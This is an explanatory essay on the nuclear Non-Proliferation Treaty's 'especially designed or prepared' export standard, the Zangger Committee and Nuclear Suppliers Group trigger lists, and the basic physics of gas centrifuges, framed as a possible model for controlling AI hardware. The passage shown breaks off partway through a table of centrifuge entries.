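# The "especially designed or prepared" standard in nuclear export control, and whether it could define controlled AI hardware and training runs

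## What nuclear trigger lists are and how a gas centrifuge works

Article III.2 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since 1970, restricts nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons. In the text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, each party "undertakes not to provide" two kinds of goods for peaceful purposes unless international safeguards cover the nuclear material involved. Paragraph (a) covers the nuclear material itself, and paragraph (b) covers equipment, and materials such as reactor graphite, "especially designed or prepared for the processing, use or production of special fissionable material". Export-control officials shorten "especially designed or prepared" to EDP.

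The article allows the trade on the condition that safeguards apply to the nuclear material, even when the item sold is a machine. For example, a state that licenses the sale of pumps for an enrichment plant must make sure that safeguards will apply to the uranium that passes through them. Most buyers already meet this condition, because a non-nuclear-weapon state that joins the NPT accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material under Article III.1. The condition matters most when the buyer is outside the treaty. Such a buyer may have no other non-proliferation obligations, as the Zangger Committee (2026), a group of supplier states, points out in a working paper for the treaty's review conference. India and Pakistan are both outside the treaty. They count as non-nuclear-weapon states because they first tested weapons after 1967, and the treaty recognizes only countries that exploded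 a device before that year as nuclear-weapon states.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". Article III.3 requires that safeguards avoid hampering economic development and the international exchange of nuclear equipment for peaceful use. Reading the phrase broadly enough to cover ordinary pumps and valves would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, but a very narrow reading would let a buyer assemble a plant from parts that nobody had to report.

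### Special fissionable material, safeguards and the lists

The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines special fissionable material as plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium "enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233", and anything that contains them. Natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium form a separate class, source material. Uranium counts as enriched as soon as its share of the lighter isotopes exceeds the share found in nature, which for uranium-235 is about 0.7 percent. So a plant that makes 4 percent uranium for a power station produces special fissionable material, as does one that makes 90 percent uranium for a bomb. The purpose in the EDP phrase is therefore a technical job, such as enriching uranium, regardless of why the buyer wants it done.

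The IAEA uses safeguards to check that states keep their commitments about nuclear material. Inspectors compare a plant's accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three objectives for a state that has accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The agency offers "credible assurances" but acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible.

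A licensing officer reviewing an order for steel cylinders needs something more specific than the treaty phrase "especially designed or prepared" (EDP), so supplier states wrote lists of items they regard as EDP. These are called trigger lists because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards. The supplier must satisfy itself that an IAEA agreement will cover the material the item processes, and must obtain a promise that nobody will divert that material to weapons.

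Two groups keep trigger lists. One is the Zangger Committee, an informal body of 39 supplier states, all parties to the NPT, that interprets Article III.2 of the treaty. Its decisions are not legally binding, and each member carries them out through its own export laws.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a separate body of 48 governments that adopts guidelines by consensus. These guidelines also have no legal force. Part 1 contains a trigger list much like the Committee's. Part 2, which dates from 1992, lists dual-use items, meaning goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses.

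### Three ways to write a control

Export controls use three kinds of test. To see how they differ, suppose a stadium's managers want to keep out knives that people might use as weapons.

They could ban knives designed or adapted as weapons, which is a design test. The ban would cover a double-edged dagger but not a chef's knife, unless somebody had ground a second edge onto it. (The words "or prepared" in the treaty phrase similarly cover an ordinary item that someone has altered for nuclear use.) To apply the rule well, the managers would need evidence of how the knife came to be made, such as drawings, the customer's order, or the maker's catalog. The guard at the gate has none of these and has to infer the purpose from the shape.

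Or they could ban every blade longer than 8 centimeters. This is a parameter test. Two guards who measure the same blade with a ruler will reach the same answer, and a visitor can check it at home. But the rule also stops the caterer with a chef's knife and lets through a short dagger made for stabbing.

The last possibility is an end-use test, which bans any object that its owner intends to use as a weapon. This would ban a sharpened screwdriver carried for that purpose but allow the caterer's tools. Inspecting the object adds little, so guards would need evidence about the person, such as what they have said, whom they came with, and what they did last time.

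Nuclear suppliers use all three tests. The NSG describes its system in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the IAEA circulated. For the trigger list, the guiding question is whether an item meets the EDP criteria, which is a design test. The dual-use entries are narrow and technically detailed, so they work mostly as parameter tests. In 2004 the group added a "catch-all" control, an end-use test for goods on neither list that are, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons program.

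Some entries combine technical thresholds with a condition about intended use. The Zangger Committee's current list, published in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), covers graphite only if its impurities absorb no more neutrons than 5 parts per million of boron would, its density exceeds 1.50 grams per cubic centimeter, and the buyer wants it for a reactor. A laboratory can test the graphite's purity and density, but the exporting government has to find out about the buyer to establish the intended use.

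According to the NSG's document, dual-use items "cannot be defined as EDP equipment" and so fall outside the Zangger Committee's mandate. This divides the work between the two committees, but a single object can fit both descriptions. For example, a metal tube may be made of an alloy that aircraft makers buy in bulk, but have a diameter that someone chose for a centrifuge. Whether the tube is dual-use or EDP then depends on why that person chose the diameter.

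The design test depends on the purpose for which an object was made, and the end-use test depends on the recipient's purpose. Licensing officers, customs inspectors and intelligence analysts often have only the object, or a description of it. Nuclear suppliers have long faced the question of whether people who see only the object can apply a rule about its purpose. Governments that want to control the chips and computations behind advanced AI without also controlling ordinary computing now face the same question.

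An inspector can infer an object's use from its shape and material if only that use requires them. This has a good chance of working for gas centrifuges, because physics tightly limits their design.

### How a gas centrifuge separates uranium

Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, is chemically almost identical to the far more common uranium-238, so enrichment plants have to separate the two by their small difference in mass. They first combine the uranium with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a solid that turns to gas when gently heated.

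The gas goes into a rotor tube, a thin-walled cylinder that spins about its long axis in a vacuum. The Federation of American Scientists' *All Spun Up*, a tutorial on centrifuges and proliferation, describes the effect of the spin as artificial gravity. The heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move slightly toward the wall, leaving the gas near the axis richer in uranium-235. The gain is small, so designers heat one end of the tube to make the gas circulate. Gas near the axis drifts toward the cool end, carrying the lighter isotope with it, and gas along the wall drifts back. The difference builds up along the length of the tube, so a longer tube separates more. Early experimental rotors were about a meter long, and the newest reach 10 to 12 meters.

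End caps hold the gas in the tube. Thin, fixed pipes along the axis feed in fresh UF6, and small scoops near the two ends draw off the enriched and depleted streams. The rotor needs bearings with almost no friction. At the top, a ring-shaped magnet can hold the rotor upright without touching it. At the bottom, a hardened steel pivot turns in a small cup, mounted on a damper that absorbs vibration.

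An electric motor at the base drives the rotor. Mains current alternates far too slowly for this motor, so a frequency changer converts the supply to a higher frequency, 600 hertz (cycles per second) or more in the Zangger Committee's description, and holds it steady to within 0.2 percent.

A single centrifuge processes only a small amount of uranium and enriches it only slightly. A plant therefore connects thousands of them with kilometers of pipe into a cascade, in which the enriched gas from one stage feeds the next. Even so, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a centrifuge plant could use 5 percent of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion method needs. It also fits in a much smaller building. Both differences make a secret plant harder to find.

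These parts differ in how much they reveal about their purpose. The rotor has to meet severe demands. The stationary parts inside the vacuum casing, according to the introductory note in the Committee's list, are neither difficult to make nor made of unusual materials. Because a plant needs so many of each part, the note suggests looking at quantity, which "can provide an important indication of end use". An official who follows that advice is judging the size of the order rather than the part itself, and a buyer can hide that size by splitting the order among several suppliers.

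### Why the rotor's material limits its speed

In theory, a centrifuge's maximum separation rises with the fourth power of the speed of its rotor wall, so 10 percent more speed brings 46 percent more separation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Engineering Considerations for Gas Centrifuges* adds that engineering compromises make the real gain substantially smaller, and that some authors prefer to estimate it with the square of the speed, which would make the gain 21 percent. Designers therefore want the wall to move as fast as its material allows.

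The wall speed v depends on the tube's diameter d and the number of turns per second f:

v = π × d × f

The Committee's list gives the wall speed of a centrifuge as on the order of 300 meters per second or more. A tube 100 millimeters across reaches 300 meters per second at about 955 turns per second, or 57,000 a minute. The frequency changer matters because the wall of the same tube would move at under 16 meters per second if it turned once for each cycle of a 50-hertz mains supply.

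At such speeds the wall tends to tear itself apart. Every piece of it would fly off in a straight line if the rest of the ring did not pull it inward, and this pull stretches the metal around the circumference. Engineers call the result hoop stress. For a thin ring of density ρ it is

σ = ρ × v²

The ring breaks when σ reaches the tensile strength of the material, so the highest possible speed is the square root of the ratio of strength to density. Density matters because, at a given speed, a denser ring is under more stress. The table applies the formula to three metals. The strengths of the aluminum alloy and the maraging steel (a very strong, nickel-rich steel) are the minimum values in the Committee's list. The densities and the strength of mild steel are round handbook figures.

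| Material | Tensile strength (gigapascals) | Density (kg per cubic meter) | Speed at which a thin ring breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild steel | 0.40 | 7,850 | about 225 m/s |
| High-strength aluminum alloy | 0.46 | 2,800 | about 405 m/s |
| Maraging steel | 1.95 | 8,000 | about 495 m/s |

Mild steel is nearly as strong as the aluminum alloy, but it fails at little more than half the speed, below 300 meters per second. Maraging steel can go about 22 percent faster than the aluminum, which increases separation by roughly half on the cautious estimate and more than doubles it on the theoretical one. Carbon fiber and similar materials can go faster still. All these figures are upper limits, and a working rotor has to stay below them.

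A thicker wall does not raise the ceiling. Take a short arc of the ring, with wall thickness t, height h and radius r, that spans a small angle θ. Its mass is ρ × t × h × r × θ, and holding it on its circle takes an inward force of ρ × t × h × θ × v². The metal on either side supplies that force by pulling on the two ends of the arc, each of area t × h, and the inward part of the two pulls comes to σ × t × h × θ. Set the two expressions equal, and t and h cancel. Doubling the thickness doubles the metal that does the holding, and also doubles the load it has to hold. (The gas presses on the wall too, but the main stress comes from the tube's own mass.)

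A thicker wall makes the tube heavier, and the bearings have to carry the extra weight. An aluminum tube one meter long and 100 millimeters across weighs about 0.9 kilograms with a 1-millimeter wall and about 2.6 kilograms with a 3-millimeter wall. Designers keep the wall as thin as they practically can, typically around a millimeter, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A thick wall is therefore some evidence that a tube was designed for another use, an argument that came up over the aluminum tubes Iraq tried to buy before the 2003 war.

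The other visible signs of a centrifuge part, its material and precision, are weaker evidence than the physics might suggest. The alloys strong and light enough for rotors are also used in aircraft frames, landing gear and rockets. Precision used to be a better sign, because a rotor has to be almost perfectly balanced and few other customers would pay for exact machining when it was expensive. Computer-controlled machine tools have since brought the cost down, and the Federation of American Scientists considers it reasonable for a rocket designer to specify the same precision as a centrifuge designer.

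## How the Zangger Committee gave an undefined treaty phrase its content

Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country that sold a reactor could decide whether to insist on inspections. IAEA membership did not oblige a state to require safeguards on its nuclear exports, as Bailey, Guthrie and colleagues (2000) point out in *PPNN Briefing Book*, a guide for delegates to the treaty's review conferences. Some suppliers asked for safeguards anyway. In 1959, for example, the agency began to apply them to natural uranium that Canada had supplied to a research reactor in Japan. The treaty's Article III.2 required every party to insist on safeguards, so the parties needed to know which goods the requirement covered.

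### How the phrase entered the treaty

The negotiators started from much vaguer language. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980) traces Article III through the drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The first American draft, of August 1965, asked parties only to cooperate in facilitating safeguards by the IAEA or an equivalent body. The American delegate explained that this wording indicated a line of policy and was not yet a precise obligation. The first Soviet draft, five weeks later, contained nothing on safeguards.

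In 1966 Senator John Pastore submitted a text containing an export rule to a committee of the US Congress. The rule would have forbidden each party to supply nuclear material or equipment to any other state, including one with nuclear weapons, unless international safeguards applied. Sweden proposed a similar rule in August 1967. A few days earlier the two superpowers had presented identical treaty drafts that left Article III blank. They had not yet settled whether the IAEA would inspect in Western Europe, where Euratom, the nuclear body of the European Communities, ran its own system.

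They filled the blank on 18 January 1968, and the article kept that wording, although Romania proposed several amendments. The new text required no safeguards on exports to nuclear-weapon states. Shaker believes that this exemption, which the Americans had put into a working draft in early 1967, was meant to let those states keep importing uranium freely from suppliers such as South Africa, and to avoid disrupting nuclear cooperation between the United States and the United Kingdom. Pastore and Sweden had referred, in Shaker's summary, to nuclear equipment in general, but the 1968 text applied only to goods "especially designed or prepared" for making or handling special fissionable material.

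Shaker explains the phrase by pointing to states outside the treaty. In a non-nuclear-weapon state that has joined, safeguards already cover whatever imported equipment produces. A state that stays outside accepts safeguards only on what it imports. Suppose such a state mines its own uranium but needs foreign equipment to build a reactor. If safeguards applied only to imported nuclear material, they would not cover the plutonium that the reactor made from local uranium. A rule that also covers equipment closes this gap.

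Shaker adds that it would be unnecessary to track how such a state uses everything it buys. He thinks the words "especially designed" should limit the control to items such as ceramic barriers for gaseous diffusion plants, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. (Gaseous diffusion enriches uranium by forcing uranium hexafluoride through these porous barriers.) This is one scholar's reading, published after supplier states had written their first lists. Among his examples, a diffusion barrier's design points to its use because few other customers want pores of that size. But heavy water and pure graphite also have buyers who own no reactor, and a sample of either does not show who those buyers are.

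### Fifteen states in Vienna

The treaty came into force in March 1970 with the phrase still undefined. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen states that sold nuclear goods or expected to sell them met informally in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. Some had joined the treaty and others were about to. According to the history attached to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990), the states wanted a common understanding of what counted as EDP equipment or material, and of the conditions and procedures for exporting it "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

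Competition mattered because a strict reading of the phrase costs money. If two countries make pumps for reactors and only one regards them as EDP, a buyer outside the treaty who wants no inspectors will order from the other. The stricter government loses the sale, the buyer still gets the pumps, and every supplier comes under pressure to adopt the loosest reading used by any of them. Governments foresaw this problem during the treaty negotiations. Shaker records that Switzerland asked in 1967 for controls on the civil plants of nuclear-weapon states as well, to keep the conditions of competition equal. Sweden worried that countries requiring safeguards on their exports to nuclear-weapon states would be at a commercial disadvantage.

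The group wrote its answer in two memoranda. Memorandum A covers nuclear material, and Memorandum B covers equipment and non-nuclear material such as graphite. The Zangger Committee dates the consensus on them to 1972, while the 1990 history dates the memoranda themselves to 14 August 1974. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) records that eight governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, sent letters about their export commitments to the head of the agency on 22 August 1974. The agency circulated the letters to its members on 3 September as Information Circular 209 (INFCIRC/209), and every later version of the list has kept that number. More governments sent letters over the next three years.

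This roundabout procedure reflects the legal standing of the memoranda. Members accepted them by exchanging notes, each of which amounted to a unilateral declaration of what the sending government would do. According to the 1990 history, the documents "have no status in international law". Article III.2 does bind its parties, so a government that exported a listed pump without safeguards would break the treaty if the pump really was EDP. But the treaty creates no body to rule on that question, and the Committee's list is only the opinion of its members.

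Every April, the members confidentially exchanged reports on what they had exported, or licensed for export, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty. Suppliers could use these reports to check whether their competitors were applying the list, but buyers could not see them.

### A definition by list

The Committee never wrote a general definition of "especially designed or prepared". Memorandum B repeats the treaty's words and then designates the goods that satisfy them, by category: reactors, materials for reactors, and plants for reprocessing spent fuel, making new fuel, separating isotopes, producing heavy water, and converting uranium and plutonium between chemical forms. An annex describes the items in each category.

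Reactor coolant pumps show how this works. The treaty covers equipment EDP for the processing, use or production of special fissionable material. Memorandum B narrows this to reactors and EDP equipment for them. The annex narrows it again, to pumps "especially designed or prepared for circulating the primary coolant", the fluid that carries heat directly from the core. An official reviewing an export application then has to decide whether the maker designed or adapted the pump for reactor coolant, rather than whether the pump contributes to the production of plutonium.

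The last step still uses the phrase without defining it. The Committee could hardly have left it out, because most power reactors are cooled with water, and an entry for pumps that can circulate water would cover many ordinary factory pumps. In effect, the Committee replaced one very broad question about purpose with dozens of narrow ones, and somebody still has to judge how much adaptation is enough. A catalog pump that the maker has fitted with leak-tight seals for a reactor probably counts as "prepared". It is harder to decide whether a pump counts if the maker has only tested it more thoroughly for the same customer.

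A few entries need no such judgment. The annex defines a complete reactor by its ability to maintain a controlled, self-sustaining fission chain reaction, whatever its owner intends to use it for.

For some plants, the annex also sets a "functionally defined boundary". A reactor includes whatever sits inside the vessel or attaches directly to it, the equipment that controls the power level, and the components that normally contain, touch or control the primary coolant. The annex then lists items inside the boundary, six in 1990 and ten today, and a government may apply the same conditions to anything else inside it. An official can therefore assess a new kind of component by where it sits in the plant and what it touches, before the Committee has agreed on an entry for it.

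That freedom comes from a clause at the end of Memorandum B, which the members repeat in their letters to the IAEA. Each government reserves the right to decide how to interpret and implement its commitment, and to require safeguards on items that the list omits. The wording has hardly changed since 1990. The right to add items suggests that the list is a minimum, but a government can also interpret the list narrowly. If it wants to sell a pump, it can decide that the maker did not especially design the pump for a reactor, and no other member can overrule it. The clause therefore allows the same uneven competition that the Vienna meetings tried to end, although disagreement over one borderline pump does less damage than disagreement over pumps in general.

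### Clarifications from 1978 to 2020

The Committee calls most changes to the annex "clarifications", which implies a legal claim that the treaty phrase already covered any items added. The suppliers have to maintain this because they cannot amend the treaty, whether they number 15 or 39.

Belgium, Italy and Switzerland contested this claim the first time it mattered. In November 1977 the Committee agreed to add plants that produce heavy water, which is water made with deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. Part of that uranium turns into plutonium, so a country can obtain bomb material without an enrichment plant. The three members objected that heavy water plants fell outside Article III.2(b) and that adding them would implicitly modify the treaty.

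The objection has some force. A heavy water plant contains no uranium or plutonium. It makes a liquid that may later go into a reactor, and only the reactor produces special fissionable material. If equipment two steps away from the plutonium is EDP for producing it, it is hard to say why equipment three steps away is not. The three governments said they would still control heavy water plants because of their commitments under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. They had stayed out of the INFCIRC/209 letters from the beginning. By November 1999 all three were signing them, and the heavy water entry was still on the list, so the objection had no lasting effect on the text.

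The amendment appeared in December 1978, and the annex grew steadily after that. The Committee added detail on gas centrifuges in February 1984, on reprocessing in August 1985 and on gaseous diffusion in February 1990. The largest expansion came in April 1994, with detailed equipment lists for enrichment by aerodynamic, chemical, laser, plasma and electromagnetic methods. The Committee updated the sections on reactors, fuel fabrication and heavy water after a review in May 1996, and added a section on uranium conversion in March 2000. It added valves for centrifuge plants in 2008.

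At first each government had to send its own letter for every change to the Committee's list, and letters about the 1984 amendment were still reaching the IAEA in 1990. In 2007 the Committee simplified its procedures and made it easier to keep its list in line with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's. The chair now sends one letter on behalf of all members.

The table compares the same entries over time to show the effect of the added detail. Its middle column comes from the IAEA's *Communications of 15 November 1999 Received from Member States* (2000).

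| Item | 1990 | 2000 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reactors | Excludes those designed to make 100 grams of plutonium a year or less | Same exclusion | Covers all fission reactors |
| Primary coolant pumps | Only pumps for liquid metal | Pumps for any primary coolant | Pumps and gas circulators for any primary coolant |
| Zirconium tubes for reactors | Over 500 kg in 12 months | Over 500 kg in 12 months | Over 10 kg |
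| Nuclear-grade graphite | Over 30 metric tons in 12 months, for any use | Over 30 metric tons in 12 months, for reactor use | Over 1 kg, for reactor use |

Most of the changes widened the control, but the graphite entry came to use a different type of test. In 1990 an exporter needed to know only the purity, density and weight of a shipment to tell whether it was controlled. The high weight threshold presumably kept small industrial orders out of the system. By 2000 the Committee had added a condition about reactor use, with a note that the exporting government would determine whether it applied. Later the Committee cut the threshold to one kilogram. Together these changes kept buyers from assembling a reactor's worth of graphite through a series of small orders, without requiring safeguards for every customer who wanted pure graphite for another purpose.

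The entry for dissolvers, the vessels in which acid dissolves spent fuel, moved in the same direction. In 1990 and 2000 it covered only "critically safe tanks", such as narrow cylinders or thin slabs. Neutrons escape easily from a narrow vessel, which keeps a chain reaction from starting in the solution. But an operator can dissolve fuel in an ordinary tank by working in small batches, and according to the current explanatory note, special shapes "are not a necessity". The entry now covers any dissolver EDP for a reprocessing plant if it withstands hot, corrosive liquid and operators can load, run and maintain it remotely. Buyers can no longer avoid the control by choosing a plainer tank, but officials have lost the most visible sign of a tank's purpose, its shape.

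In one part of the annex, however, the Committee made the buyer's purpose irrelevant. Plants that separate isotopes for medicine or research can closely resemble uranium enrichment plants, so the section on isotope separation covers gas centrifuges and diffusion, plasma and aerodynamic equipment whether the intended use is uranium or a stable isotope. For lasers and chemical methods, governments decide case by case, depending on the element. The annex describes these controls as "complementary" to those on EDP equipment, which implies that the treaty phrase alone does not cover them.

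### The November 2025 revision

The current list, INFCIRC/209/Rev.6, came with a letter dated 13 November 2025 explaining each change. Most of the changes concern heavy water, and they show that the Committee applies different tests to goods from the same plant.

One change removed infrared absorption analyzers, which earlier lists had named among the equipment for heavy water plants. These instruments shine infrared light through a sample and, because heavy and ordinary water absorb different wavelengths, can show how far the plant has concentrated the deuterium. According to the letter in the IAEA's circular, the analyzers used in heavy water plants "are not especially designed or prepared for heavy water production". The list marks the entry as out of use since 28 November 2023, so the members apparently settled the matter two years before announcing it.

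Here the Committee applied the design test at its strictest. It did not dispute that heavy water plants use these analyzers, but concluded that use in a plant does not make a general-use instrument especially designed for it, even when the instrument helps to make a controlled material. For decades, however, the list had designated the analyzers as EDP, which the Committee now says they are not. It is unclear from the letter whether the instruments had changed or the original entry was a mistake. Either way, a firm that exported analyzers before 2023 had to follow a rule that did not fit the treaty phrase, and nothing in the system obliged the Committee to check whether it did.

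The heavy water entry covers deuterium and its compounds when the ratio of deuterium to ordinary hydrogen exceeds 1 to 5,000, in amounts above 200 kilograms of deuterium atoms per country per year, or about one metric ton of pure heavy water. The ratio threshold excludes little, since ordinary water already contains about one deuterium atom for every 6,400 of hydrogen, but a condition already present in 1990 limits the entry to material for use in a nuclear reactor. The 2025 revision adds a note, modeled on the one for graphite, that the exporting government will determine whether a shipment is for reactor use, and that shipments for other uses are not covered.

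Heavy water for a reactor and heavy water for a chemical company are the same substance, so officials have to judge the intended use from contracts, the buyer's assurances and what they know of the buyer's business. The use can also change after the sale. A company that buys two tons for its laboratories still has most of it years later and could sell it to a reactor operator. The Committee's re-export conditions would not cover that resale, because they apply to items on the list, and heavy water sold for non-reactor use is not on it. A cautious government can still choose to ask for safeguards or assurances, but it risks losing the order to a less cautious one.

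The revision also adds three newer ways of making heavy water, all using a catalyst to move deuterium between hydrogen gas and water. The older methods need large quantities of toxic or flammable fluids under pressure. The newer ones run at moderate temperatures and pressures on equipment that, according to the annex, differs little from that used throughout the chemical industry. Two of the three make sense only as part of a large plant that already produces hydrogen for other customers. The world's largest hydrogen plants could produce about 20 to 60 metric tons of heavy water a year this way, according to the annex's estimate.

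This leaves few design features to test. The new entry covers complete columns especially designed or prepared for hydrogen isotope exchange. They must be made of carbon or stainless steel, operate at about 1 to 40 atmospheres, operate at 20 to 200 degrees Celsius, and contain a platinum catalyst treated to repel water. Many industrial columns meet the first three conditions. The catalyst distinguishes these columns, and the annex describes it as relatively difficult to manufacture on a large scale at reasonable cost. An inspector who finds it has good evidence of the column's purpose. But the entry applies to columns packed with the catalyst, so its wording would not cover an empty column and catalyst shipped separately.

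The annex has a partial remedy for this. The introduction to its heavy water section includes a warning that items that are not individually EDP "can be assembled into systems which are especially designed or prepared" for producing heavy water, and the section on uranium conversion has the same warning. This suits chemical plants, whose purpose often depends on how ordinary parts are connected. The warning helps an official who has the drawings for the whole system, but it is much less useful to one who sees a single crate, or to several officials in different countries who each see one.

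The entry for coolant pumps, which the revision left in place, is firmer evidence. Its explanatory note lists features the pumps may have, such as elaborate seals against leaks. It also includes in the definition pumps certified to Section III, Division I, Subsection NB of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, or to equivalent standards. Subsection NB sets the rules for Class 1 nuclear components. The 2000 version referred more vaguely to "NC-1 equivalent standards".

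A certificate is good evidence of purpose because it is expensive, and a paper mill has no reason to pay for a pump that meets the rules for a reactor. The official also does not have to infer the purpose from the pump's design, because an engineering body has already published what a nuclear pump requires, for safety reasons unrelated to export control. The note does not limit the entry to certified pumps, however, so a pump designed for a reactor but never certified is still EDP, and the official has to judge it by its design. A government that wants to avoid inspectors may well care less about certificates than an electricity company does. The code therefore works best for ordinary commercial trade, where buyers have their own reasons to want the certificate.

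### Objections from importing states

Countries that buy nuclear technology have objected more to who writes the list than to particular entries on it. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, has complained at many review conferences that a group of sellers decides in private what the treaty restricts, and that this slows the peaceful trade that Article III.3 and Article IV protect. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland had made the sharpest legal version of this argument inside the Committee in 1977, saying that if suppliers can add items by calling them clarifications, they can enlarge the treaty without asking the other parties.

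The conferences, which meet every five years or so, have neither rejected the Zangger Committee's work nor fully adopted it. The Committee's working paper for the 2026 conference lists their references to its work. The 1975 conference noted in its final document that a number of suppliers had adopted minimum safeguards requirements for their exports, but didn't name the group. The 1985 conference said in its final document that improvements to the list should take account of advances in technology, which the Committee reads as an endorsement of its main activity. In 1990 a conference committee mentioned the Zangger Committee by name and urged all states to adopt its requirements for nuclear cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty, but the conference ended without a final declaration.

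Later texts focus more on how suppliers should behave. In 1995 a working group invited states to consider applying the Committee's understandings and called for consultations among all interested states. The conference adopted the principle that "transparency in nuclear export controls should be promoted" through dialogue and cooperation among the parties. In 2000 the delegates could not agree on a text that mentioned the Committee, but they recommended periodic review of the list of items that trigger safeguards and asked that any supplier arrangement be transparent. The final document of 2010 encouraged states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" when they develop national controls, again without naming the Committee. The conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without a consensus document. Even this record, compiled by suppliers who had every reason to collect the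 favorable passages, shows that the parties as a whole have never accepted the list as the definition of the treaty phrase.

The Committee's main reply is that the treaty requires something like its list. Every party has promised not to export EDP equipment without safeguards, and nobody can keep that promise without deciding what the equipment is. The members also say the controls help peaceful trade, a point they say they strengthened in their recent papers. Their conditions of supply are aimed at non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty, which are now very few. The list affects a developing country that has joined the treaty mainly when that country wants to re-export something, because the suppliers expect it to use the list when deciding whether to allow the sale.

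This answers the charge of obstruction better than the charge of exclusion. In 2001 the Committee began an outreach program to explain its work to other parties, partly for transparency. It describes the program as informal and technical, and says the program "will not be a political dialogue". Before the 2015 conference, the Committee invited every party to the treaty to co-sponsor its working paper. Any party that supplies nuclear goods, or could supply them, can join the Committee if it is prepared to apply the understandings and all existing members consent. A country that only buys nuclear goods can therefore ask the Committee to explain an entry, but it has no vote on what the entry covers.

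## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group words its centrifuge controls

The Zangger Committee interprets the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its rules did not extend to suppliers outside the treaty. The rules also covered goods but not know-how. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own history, which the IAEA circulated, the test "demonstrated that nuclear technology transferred for peaceful purposes could be misused". In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to discuss stricter conditions. France did not join the treaty until 1992, so an agreement among treaty parties could not have included it.

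The London group agreed on its guidelines in 1977 and published them through the IAEA in early 1978 as INFCIRC/254. According to *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, a survey by the London research organization VERTIC, the group generally accepted the Committee's trigger list, and with it the EDP phrase.

### What the guidelines added

A country with centrifuge drawings can make its own parts instead of importing them. The March 2000 version of the guidelines, published in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2000), therefore covers copies. A government that sells an enrichment plant, its most critical components or the technology for it should first get the buyer to promise that safeguards will apply to every plant of the same type that the buyer builds within an agreed period. All gas centrifuge plants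 count as the same type because the definition depends only on the physical process, so inspectors don't have to prove that the buyer copied an imported design.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995), the October 1995 revision, had already extended the controls to technology for every listed item. Technology here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use the item. Published information and basic scientific research are exempt.

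The guidelines also ask suppliers to hold back from selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. In 2000 this was a general appeal, with a rule that a buyer should not enrich uranium above 20 percent in an imported plant without the seller's consent. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) instead lists conditions for sales. Among other things, the buyer must belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply with its safeguards agreement and report to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls. For established enrichment methods, sellers should avoid sharing manufacturing know-how as far as practicable, and should supply equipment on terms that do not let the buyer copy it.

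In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) tightened the conditions for exporting EDP items. The Committee's conditions require safeguards on the material that an exported item processes. The NSG requires safeguards on all the nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state's present and future peaceful activities, with a narrow exception for equipment that existing plants need to run safely. For example, a country outside the treaty that keeps one reactor closed to inspectors can still buy an EDP pump for another reactor under the Committee's conditions if it accepts safeguards there, but the NSG's guidelines rule out the sale. In 2008 the NSG made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's formation, and allowed sales to Indian civil sites under safeguards.

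In 1994, the group added an end-use test to Part 1. Suppliers should authorize a sale only when they are satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every other condition. But this test applies only to items on the trigger list, so officials must first decide whether an item is EDP.

### Which version applies

The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), a page that lists the revisions, dates the fourth revision of Part 1 to 15 March 2000 and the fifth to 16 January 2002. An exporter of metal tubes in 2001 therefore worked from the March 2000 text, whose entry for rotor tubes has the same wording and limits as the 1995 entry.

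The fourteenth revision followed in 2019, when Kazakhstan chaired the group. Its Russian edition is the IAEA's *Сообщение, полученное от Постоянного представительства Казахстана* (2019). In July 2023 the members agreed on further changes to the trigger list, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group announced in *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023). That version of the trigger list appears to be current, because the only list update featured on the group's home page in June 2026 concerned the dual-use list.

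The Nuclear Suppliers Group explains on its website that yearly updates like this one are only preliminary. Every three years it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA for official publication. The guidelines take effect only through national law, so exporters in two countries can face different limits at the same time.

### The centrifuge entries

The table shows the main entries for the centrifuge and its power supply as of March 2000. The heading above them covers components "especially designed or prepared for use in gas centrifuges", and most of the entries repeat the phrase. "Rotor materials" refers to maraging steel with a tensile strength of at least 2.05 gigapascals, aluminum alloys with a tensile strength of at least 0.46 gigapascals, and very strong, stiff fibers for composites.

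| Entry | Measurements | Material | What mainly identifies the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rotor assembly | None | Rotor materials | Its assembled form |
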